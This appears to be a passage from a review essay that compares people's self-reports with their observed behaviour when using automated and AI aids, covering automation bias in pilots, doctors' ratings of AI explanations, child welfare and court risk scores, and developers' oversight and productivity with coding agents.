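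A pilot's equipment may matter as much as the rule the pilot has in mind. Aviation Today describes a separate study in which 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the fault automatically.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Psychologists use the term automation bias for following an automated cue instead of checking other available information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka considers two explanations for errors like the pilots'. People may not check the other instruments, or they may check them but discount what they find because they trust the computer more. People who never checked can still sincerely believe in a rule about checking, but those who saw the contrary evidence and overrode it were following a different rule from the one on the questionnaire.

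In one of the experiments, 80 students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with an aid that prompted them to respond to events. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed 41% of these, while students without it missed 3%. On six others its recommendation contradicted the gauges or map, and students followed it 65% of the time. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it (89 against 84).

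Afterwards, these students estimated that the aid's prompts had been right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. An interviewer who heard only the estimate would expect them to be wary of the aid, but they had gone along with most of its mistakes. Some of their other answers were more closely related to their behaviour. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more false prompts (0.66). Those who thought the aid had often prompted them wrongly followed fewer false prompts, perhaps because a person has to check a prompt to discover that it is wrong.

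Another experiment, with 144 students, tested whether a rule to verify the aid's prompts would make people do so. Students told only that they could verify the prompts followed an average of 3.8 of the six false ones. Those told that they must verify every prompt followed 3.3, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. Having a second crew member made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt, so people can evidently know a rule, and even have it on the screen, without acting on it. The only thing that helped was explaining the errors people tend to make with such aids, which lowered the average to 2.6.

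To find out whether people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges or had checked and discounted them, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios set in an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power station. In each scenario, a computer and the gauges disagreed, and the text stated how reliable each was. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer, so Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges.

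That conclusion may be right, but the scenarios are weak support for it. Students said what they would do, so their stated intentions are being used to explain observed behaviour. They were also shown the conflicting evidence, whereas a pilot has to notice it. The average hid differences between people too, since students given the aeroplane scenario tended to lean moderately towards either the computer or the gauges. A third explanation is that some of the pilots may have preferred acting to waiting, since a fire alert calls for action and a normal gauge does not. In the car and nuclear scenarios, students tended to side with whichever source recommended doing something, especially if doing nothing might release radiation.

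Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a more direct test. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the log recorded everything the student had opened before accepting a diagnosis. In the second of two experiments, the aid eventually gave 88 students a wrong diagnosis, which 11 of them accepted. As soon as each student had accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had checked and what the readings had been.

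| What the 11 students had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Left some of the necessary readings unopened | 6 |
| Opened all of them, but could not correctly report what they had seen | 4 |
| Opened all of them, knew that they contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway | 1 |

Discounting therefore explains only one case, and the student in that case could not give a clear reason for it. Three of the four students in the middle row said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but the reading they had looked at was much lower. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall everything they had checked, so the questions were not too hard to answer.

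The three mistaken reports resemble the pilots' false memories, but these students had almost no time to forget. They probably made the errors while looking at the readings, because they checked them out of habit and paid little attention. The numbers are tiny, but the first experiment also supports this explanation, since 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Neither the log nor the students' own accounts can therefore be taken as proof of careful checking.

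Students' trust ratings also did not closely match how much they checked. Those who had seen a wrong diagnosis early on lost trust in the aid and slowly regained some of it as the aid kept working, but they did not check less as their trust returned. They opened about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

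The best explanation for the pilots' behaviour is also that their attention lapsed and their memory filled in what should have been there. They knew what counts as evidence of a fire but seem not to have realised how little of it they had looked for.

### Doctors' ratings of AI explanations

Designers of medical AI often add an explanation to each recommendation, then ask doctors whether it was useful. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared such ratings with what the doctors prescribed. They gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked for doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor decided 16 cases, some without help, some after seeing what other doctors had prescribed, some with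 a dose recommended by an AI system, and some with the same kind of recommendation plus a list of the facts about the patient that had most influenced it.

In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who saw an AI recommendation chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who had no help on the same case. The difference was 85 when the recommendation came with an explanation. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt self-reports as a way to evaluate explanations.

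The same results could be used to defend the doctors. On average, the explanations made no detectable difference and the doctors had a low opinion of them, so as a group the doctors were about right. If the explanations influenced hardly anyone, there was also very little influence for the individual ratings to match.

Closeness to the recommended dose is a poor measure of how useful an explanation was. A doctor might have prescribed nearly that dose without any advice. Another might have moved away from it because the explanation helpfully exposed a bad recommendation. This could well have happened, since several doctors commented that the facts listed made no physiological sense. The doctors' general enthusiasm for AI, measured before the task, also failed to predict whether they followed its advice. That is less surprising, because general attitudes seldom predict particular acts.

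In a later experiment by the same team, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, had 19 intensive care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a hospital simulation suite. A physician examined the "patient", chose doses, and saw an AI recommendation with four explanations beside it, then could keep or change the doses. The researchers had made some of the recommendations unsafe.

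The physicians spent longer looking at unsafe recommendations. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself rather than the explanations. How often they looked at each explanation did not correlate with how useful they said it was.

With 19 people, however, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. Physicians may also look at an explanation without finding it useful. They gave their lowest rating to the explanation that displayed examples from the AI's training data, but they looked at it about six times as much as its size alone would predict, more than at any of the others. Perhaps they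 were trying to work out what it meant.

Recommendations themselves do change prescriptions. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians also prescribed before and after seeing the AI's advice, and they changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials. Recording both doses measures influence much better than comparing different doctors, but a physician may still change a dose just because she has had a second chance to think.

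Researchers still have good reason to record gaze. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), on chest X-rays, argues that ratings of trust and usefulness cannot show whether a reader went back to the image to check the AI's claims. But the mismatch in the intensive care experiments may well have arisen because the questionnaire, the doses and the eye-tracker measured three different things, so those experiments do not establish that doctors misjudge what helps them.

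### Physicians reasoning aloud about sepsis

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) examine what happens between seeing the AI's output and prescribing. They think of a screen as a collection of separate pieces of information, each of which can affect a different part of the doctor's reasoning. They object that most research treats AI advice as something a person either accepts or ignores. They designed eight kinds of information for sepsis treatment, including unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended plan. In one prototype, a physician could select a plan and see the predicted risk that the patient would need a second-line drug, along with how often clinicians had chosen that plan for similar patients.

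The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they treated complex cases with the prototypes. Some information helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case, some led them to consider alternatives, and some helped them settle on a plan. Physicians valued information if it concerned a part of the decision they wanted help with, suited what they were trying to do at that moment, and added to what they already knew.

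These findings suggest another reason why ratings and doses might not match. Suppose an AI system points out an abnormal result, which makes a physician consider heart failure. She rules it out and gives the fluid she had planned. Her dose is unchanged, so by that measure the AI had no influence, yet she could truthfully call it useful. If the AI's usefulness varies from case to case, a single rating at the end of an experiment also averages over cases in which it helped and cases in which it hindered.

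Thinking aloud can reveal such effects, which a questionnaire at the end would probably miss, but not influences that the physician fails to notice. If seeing a suggested dose first had pulled her own estimate towards it, she might have described her reasoning in good faith without mentioning this. She may also have said more about the AI than she would have thought about it in silence, because the researchers were plainly interested in it. The researchers could test for these effects by showing each piece of information in a random half of cases and comparing the treatments chosen, with some physicians working silently. Sivaraman and colleagues set out to learn how AI information enters a physician's reasoning, so their study does not show whether physicians' accounts differ from their behaviour.

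### Screening calls about children

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether to "screen in" a report for investigation. Since 2016, a computer model has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The workers' decisions are on record, and two studies from 2022 examined how they used the score.

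In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed workers. If decisions had been based on the algorithm's score alone, the share of reports screened in would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the difference was 9 points. In the interviews, workers said they assessed the family's whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations.

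In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed workers at a child welfare agency that used a predictive model to score cases. The workers drew on case details that the model did not have. They also knew that it predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while they had to decide whether the child was in danger now. But the agency put pressure on them over how they used the score, so their own judgement was not the only influence on when they departed from it.

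The records confirm the workers' claim that they did not simply follow the score. They are weaker evidence of the workers' reasons, because random decisions would also narrow the racial difference. If workers had followed the score in 45% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest, a 20-point difference would have shrunk to 9 points without anyone assessing a family's situation. A stronger test would compare cases with the same score and check whether decisions varied with facts that the workers had mentioned but the model lacked. Kawakami's observations make the workers' explanation more believable, since they include workers using such facts in actual cases.

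The workers were in some ways better informants than the pilots, because they routinely disagreed with the score and had to think about those disagreements. A pilot may go a whole career without a false fire alert, and so never learn what he would do about one.

### Risk scores in criminal courts

American courts use similar scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to return for trial. The sociologist Angèle Christin did fieldwork among legal professionals who were supposed to use these scores, and compared them with web journalists whose employers track the popularity of their articles. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), she describes a gap in both settings between the algorithms' intended and actual effects, which she calls "decoupling". Both groups limited the algorithms' effect on their daily work by dragging their feet, gaming the numbers and openly criticising the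 tools.

This gap is mostly between an organisation's account and its staff's behaviour. A court can announce that it now bases decisions on risk scores while its judges pay them little attention. A judge who says she distrusts the scores and then ignores them is acting consistently. The discrepancy appears only if a researcher interviews the administrator and observes the judge, much as LaPiere may have compared a manager's letter with a desk clerk's welcome. Christin could distinguish the organisation's account from the staff's behaviour because she had watched and talked to the people expected to use the tools.

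Her fieldwork also shows why records alone can mislead. Suppose a probation officer decides that a defendant is low-risk, then answers the doubtful items on the form so that the score comes out low. In the court's database the score and the officer's recommendation agree, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the officer had followed the tool. Only someone who had seen the officer fill in the form, or whom the officer trusted enough to tell, would know that the answers had been chosen to fit the recommendation.

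### Overseeing AI in hiring and lending

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human overseers to catch harmful AI decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In an experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. To help explain the results, the researchers then held interviews and workshops with volunteers from the experiment, and consulted policymakers and experts on fair AI.

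The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected those decisions. In the interviews, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

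The experiment compares what overseers did with what they are supposed to do, so it does not show professionals breaking rules they had stated themselves. The interviews suggest that many were pursuing a different goal from the one lawmakers intend, which is a simpler explanation than a lack of self-knowledge. An overseer looking for the most profitable borrower has no particular reason to notice that the system marks women down.

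However, "I was thinking of the company" is also a socially acceptable explanation for a biased decision, and the people who gave it had volunteered to be interviewed. The explanation would be more convincing if it helped predict their choices. Researchers could test this by giving professionals pairs of applicants who would be equally profitable and differ only in gender or nationality. If an overseer accepted a recommendation against one applicant but rejected the same recommendation against the other, the company's interests could not explain the difference.

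## AI tools in software development and office work

Like the recruiters and bankers in the European experiment, software developers now oversee AI systems as part of their job. Many use coding agents, which can write code, run it and change a project's files on their own, and the developer is supposed to check the result. Researchers have asked developers how they check it and how much time the tools save them, and a developer can answer one of these questions accurately but not the other.

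### How developers say they check an agent's code

The 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gave very different accounts of how they checked an agent's work. One said of serious software, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another looked at the agent's plan and did not care what it did in between. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed a summary of the changes. How closely a developer checked could also depend on the job, and one let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter.

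The interviews are good evidence of the range of practices and the reasons for them. For example, developers explained that they split work into small pieces to make each change easier to review. But the researchers wanted to know how developers "actually" oversee agents, and they didn't observe anyone doing it. Developers' accounts of skipping checks are fairly believable because they don't flatter the speaker, but their accounts of careful reading need more support, especially as 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and may not have wanted to seem careless to colleagues.

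Even a true account of careful reading can mislead. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. A screen recording might well have confirmed that they read the code, as the log in Manzey's experiment confirmed that some students had opened every reading they needed, but it would not have shown whether they could spot a mistake.

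In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers at work. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting an AI system's code instead of carefully reviewing it. Each developer spent 45 minutes on a task of their own choice, thinking aloud over Zoom, and then answered questions for half an hour. Nine reviewed every change their AI agent made. Three, all working on something unfamiliar, let the agent write the code and did not necessarily read it, though they monitored its decisions and how the program behaved. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

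One exception to careful review appears in both the interviews and the observations. Dhanorkar's interviewees tended to trust agents on subjects they did not know, and the developers Huang's team watched read least when the subject was least familiar to them. Three people is a small sample, but an interviewer who asks only about a developer's usual work could easily miss this pattern.

### Whether the observations support the survey

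Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 developers, and some of the answers match what the researchers observed. Fifty respondents mentioned setting the design or requirements themselves. All 11 of the observed developers who were creating new features also controlled the design, by writing the plan, revising the agent's draft or having the agent polish their own. They typically asked the agent for about two steps at a time, even when the plan had more than 70.

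There is almost no basis for comparing how developers say they check code with what they do, because the survey never asked respondents how they checked the agent's work, though some volunteered it. The closest question was how often they felt they had to change the code, and the average answer was in the middle of a five-point scale. That doesn't show how they checked it, since a developer can read all the code and change nothing, or change one line after a crash without having read the rest.

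The study also observed and surveyed different people. The observations focused on developers who had adopted AI tools because their workplaces required it, while the survey went to people who had shown an interest in such tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. So the study cannot show whether a developer who claims to review carefully does so.

The figure of nine out of 13 may also overstate how common full review is. These developers knew researchers were watching, had to talk about what they were doing, and had chosen a task they were willing to show. Huang and colleagues conclude that experienced developers validate everything an agent produces, but this is true of the sessions only if trying out the program counts as validation. The researchers concede elsewhere that developers may not always read the code.

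### Reviewing code and approving commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about checking an AI agent's actions while it works. The agent may ask permission to run a command, read a file or use the internet. These actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

In the survey, which ran in August and September 2026, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these developers, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

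The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes developers who said they often approved just one of the seven kinds of action without close review. For any single kind, the share of all respondents who said this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for internet access. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action quickly can be reasonable.

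The two answers are compatible because one is about code and the other is about commands. But they show that a researcher can learn little about how a developer handles permissions from how that developer describes reviewing code. The question "Do you check what the agent does?" would mix up the two.

Some other answers suggest that safeguards can have little effect. Although 63% of respondents said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, approval offers no protection if the developer gives it without looking. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The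 difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

These are all self-reports about the past month, and respondents may have used words like "often" and "sometimes" differently. The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203, after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few that seemed to come from AI systems, including one that began, "A strong survey response would be:".

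Approval logs alone would not show how closely developers supervise agents. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who approves everything may still be supervising the agent by watching it and stopping it when it goes wrong. In the survey, 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed.

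| Study | Evidence | What it can establish about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Interviews with 17 developers | Which ways of checking developers report, and their reasons |
| Huang and colleagues | 13 observed sessions and a survey of 99 other developers | What 13 people did in one session |
| Wu and colleagues | Survey of 203 developers | Which habits respondents report, and which tend to go together |

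In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals. They prioritize interviews over measurement because they want to learn things that logs don't record, such as what developers consider careful enough under a deadline. They intend to use a technique called laddering, in which the interviewer keeps asking "why" until the answer reaches a value such as professional integrity. However, people readily give respectable motives when asked why, so the answers may be better evidence of what developers think justifies a check than of whether they make it.

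A direct test would follow one developer and one piece of agent-written code. Software would record which changes the developer opened and for how long. The same day, before either of them saw the record, an interviewer would ask the developer how they had checked the code. In a practice project, the researchers could also plant a mistake, as Mosier's team did with the false fire alert, to see whether the developer read carefully enough to find it.

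### Estimated and logged testing time

Researchers compared developers' beliefs about their work with logs of it well before coding agents existed. Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*, used code editor plug-ins to record the work of 2,443 developers over two and a half years. When registering for one of the plug-ins, developers estimated that they spent about half their time on testing, but the logs showed about a quarter.

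The developers may have taken "half" from a common belief rather than from thinking about their own work. Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a famous book on software projects, that testing takes half of development time, and the claim has become folklore in the field. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected people to repeat a shared belief like this when asked about themselves.

The estimate and the log did not measure quite the same thing. The log covered work on automated tests inside the programming software but left out trying a program by hand and running tests on another computer, so developers who counted these could honestly have given a higher figure. Developers also gave their estimates when they registered a project, so some may have been predicting what they would do.

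*An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021) cites earlier research with a similar mismatch for debugging, the work of finding and fixing faults. Developers said that debugging took between 20% and 60% of their working time, while logs showed them using the debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, for 14% of their active time in the programming software. This comparison is even looser, since people also debug by reading code or thinking about it.

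### The 2025 trial of AI and developers' speed

Finding out whether an AI tool saves time requires a comparison with work done without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years.

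1. The developer listed tasks, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it.
2. The researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task.
3. The developer did the work, usually recording the screen, and reported how long it had taken.
4. At the end of the study, the developer estimated how much AI had changed the time that tasks took.

The last column of the table applies the average results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

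| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 |

Using the tools had hardly changed the developers' minds. Experts who had only read about the trial were even less accurate: economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

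The measured result also came from self-reports, because the researchers calculated it from the times that developers had noted for each task. They could compare some of these times with screen recordings. The developers' reports on single tasks were usable, even though the same developers were wrong about the difference AI had made.

The developers could also predict fairly well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the reported times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But a developer who fixes a fault in two hours with AI never finds out how long the same fault would have taken without it. They have to estimate that time, and on average these developers estimated it much too high.

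One reason may be that AI made the work feel easier, as some developers reported. In the recordings the researchers analysed, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Becker and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers were trading speed for ease.

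The trial provides less evidence about whether developers described their strategies correctly. Huang and colleagues report that 75% of the developers in it said they read every line of AI-written code. In the recordings, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Checking whether they read every line would also require knowing how much code the AI wrote.

The slowdown occurred with the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers also knew their projects so well that an AI system had little to add. The result is therefore not evidence that current agents slow developers down. The more lasting finding for interview research is that experienced people who had just spent many hours with a tool could misjudge its effect by about 40 percentage points.

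### Why the next trial gave an unreliable signal

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They completed more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. However, METR concluded that the trial's results were unreliable and that the true time saving was probably larger.

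The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

A trial of AI tools can miss a large benefit if developers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts three of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other seven. AI saves 24% of the time over all ten tasks, but if the developer withholds those three, the trial will find no saving.

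Other developers left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was banned. METR could also no longer be sure how much time developers spent on a task, because they often did something unrelated while waiting for an agent.

Here the developers' accounts corrected the measurement. METR learned by asking developers that they were withholding the tasks best suited to AI, which the times alone would not have shown. It also relied partly on conversations with participants when it judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Those conversations are better evidence of which tasks were withheld than of how much time AI saved, because developers know which tasks they kept back but have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

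### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of the work, since people might use AI to speed up work of little value, such as making a chart nobody needs. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of respondents' work ranged from 1.4 to 2 across three versions of the question.

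METR gives several reasons for doubting that the gains were this large. Its own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and had corrected their estimates. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. A third respondent's agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the work was better described as faster or more plentiful than as more valuable. These checks do not show that the typical answer was inflated, because exaggeration is bound to be more common among the most extreme answers.

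The third reason is the overestimate in the first trial. METR knew of no other study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. But that trial involved 16 people and older tools, so subtracting 40 points from a 2026 survey answer would not correct it.

Respondents' answers to the questions about value were moderately correlated, which suggests that they had a real impression of AI's effect, but not that the impression was accurate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from representative.

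The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests that a future study could give such questions real consequences by including some chance that people lose access for a month. Researchers would then learn what people accept in return for losing the tools, which is closer to behaviour. The study would still measure how much people want AI rather than how much faster it makes them.

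### Working with AI or handing work over

Outside software, Anthropic (2025) compared what professionals said about AI with how people used its Claude models. An AI system interviewed 1,250 professionals, 1,000 of them from a general range of occupations, for 10 to 15 minutes each. In the general group, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, where AI collaborates with a person on a task, and 35% described it as automation, where AI does the task directly. In Anthropic's usage data, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation.

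The two figures measure different things in different samples, so comparing them does not show that people hand over more of their work than they admit.

| | Interviews | Usage data |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person's main way of using AI | A task |
| People | Professionals recruited through crowdwork sites | Claude users |
| Tools | Any AI tool | Claude |
| Source of the label | The person's description | Anthropic's classification of conversations |

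Both figures could be true of the same people, even if everyone describes their own use accurately. Suppose 100 professionals each bring ten tasks to an AI system. Sixty-five of them collaborate with it on six tasks each and hand over four, so they say their use is mainly collaborative. The other 35 collaborate with it on two tasks each and hand over eight. Of the 1,000 tasks, 460 are then collaborative, or 46%, which is almost exactly the share in the usage data.

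The word "automation" is also a problem, because Anthropic's classification applies it to what it calls feedback loops, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Someone who goes back and forth like this may well think of it as collaboration.

Anthropic lists five possible explanations for the difference, including differences between the samples and the possibility that people rework Claude's answers after the conversation ends. Only two of the five concern whether people describe their use accurately. Yet its discussion of limitations refers to a "gap between perception and practice", which the comparison cannot establish.

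There may be some underreporting, though. In the general group, 69% mentioned that using AI at work can carry a social stigma, and a fact-checker told the interviewer that they hid their process from colleagues. All 125 people interviewed in creative jobs said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many then acknowledged that AI had sometimes made the creative decisions. The interviewer would have missed this by asking only what people wanted. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

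### Linking survey answers to the same people's usage

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report avoids one of these problems by drawing its survey answers and usage data from the same people. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions from each person and left out anyone with fewer than five.

People who automated a larger share of their sessions said that AI could do more of their work. They were also more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. This link does not show why people with different habits hold different views. Handing over whole tasks may teach people what AI can do, or people who already believe in AI may hand over more.

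The report compares how much of their work people thought AI could do entirely on its own with the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude. People's answers were higher in occupations where that share was higher, but they consistently exceeded it. This doesn't show that people exaggerated, since a lawyer may correctly believe that AI could draft a contract and still draft it herself. The comparison also uses averages for occupations, so it cannot show whether any one person was right. The report does not compare respondents' descriptions of how they use Claude with their sessions, so it does not test whether people know their own habits.

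In the survey, 68% of respondents also said that they learned more with AI, and heavy automators were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode without the person noticing, so the answers don't settle whether people who hand over their work stop learning. Usage records can't settle it either, but a test of what respondents could do without Claude would address the question.

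Anthropic could use the same method to test self-knowledge by adding one question, such as "In how many of your last 20 sessions did you give Claude a whole task with little further input?" The question would have to define a whole task as Anthropic's classifier does, and ask only about Claude because the records don't cover use of other companies' tools. The sessions would have to come from the period the question covers.

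Even then, 20 randomly sampled sessions would be too few to check any one person's answer closely, just as ten occasions were too few for the nurses in the hand hygiene study. But across thousands of respondents the sampling errors would largely cancel out, so the average could show whether people tend to underestimate how much they hand over.
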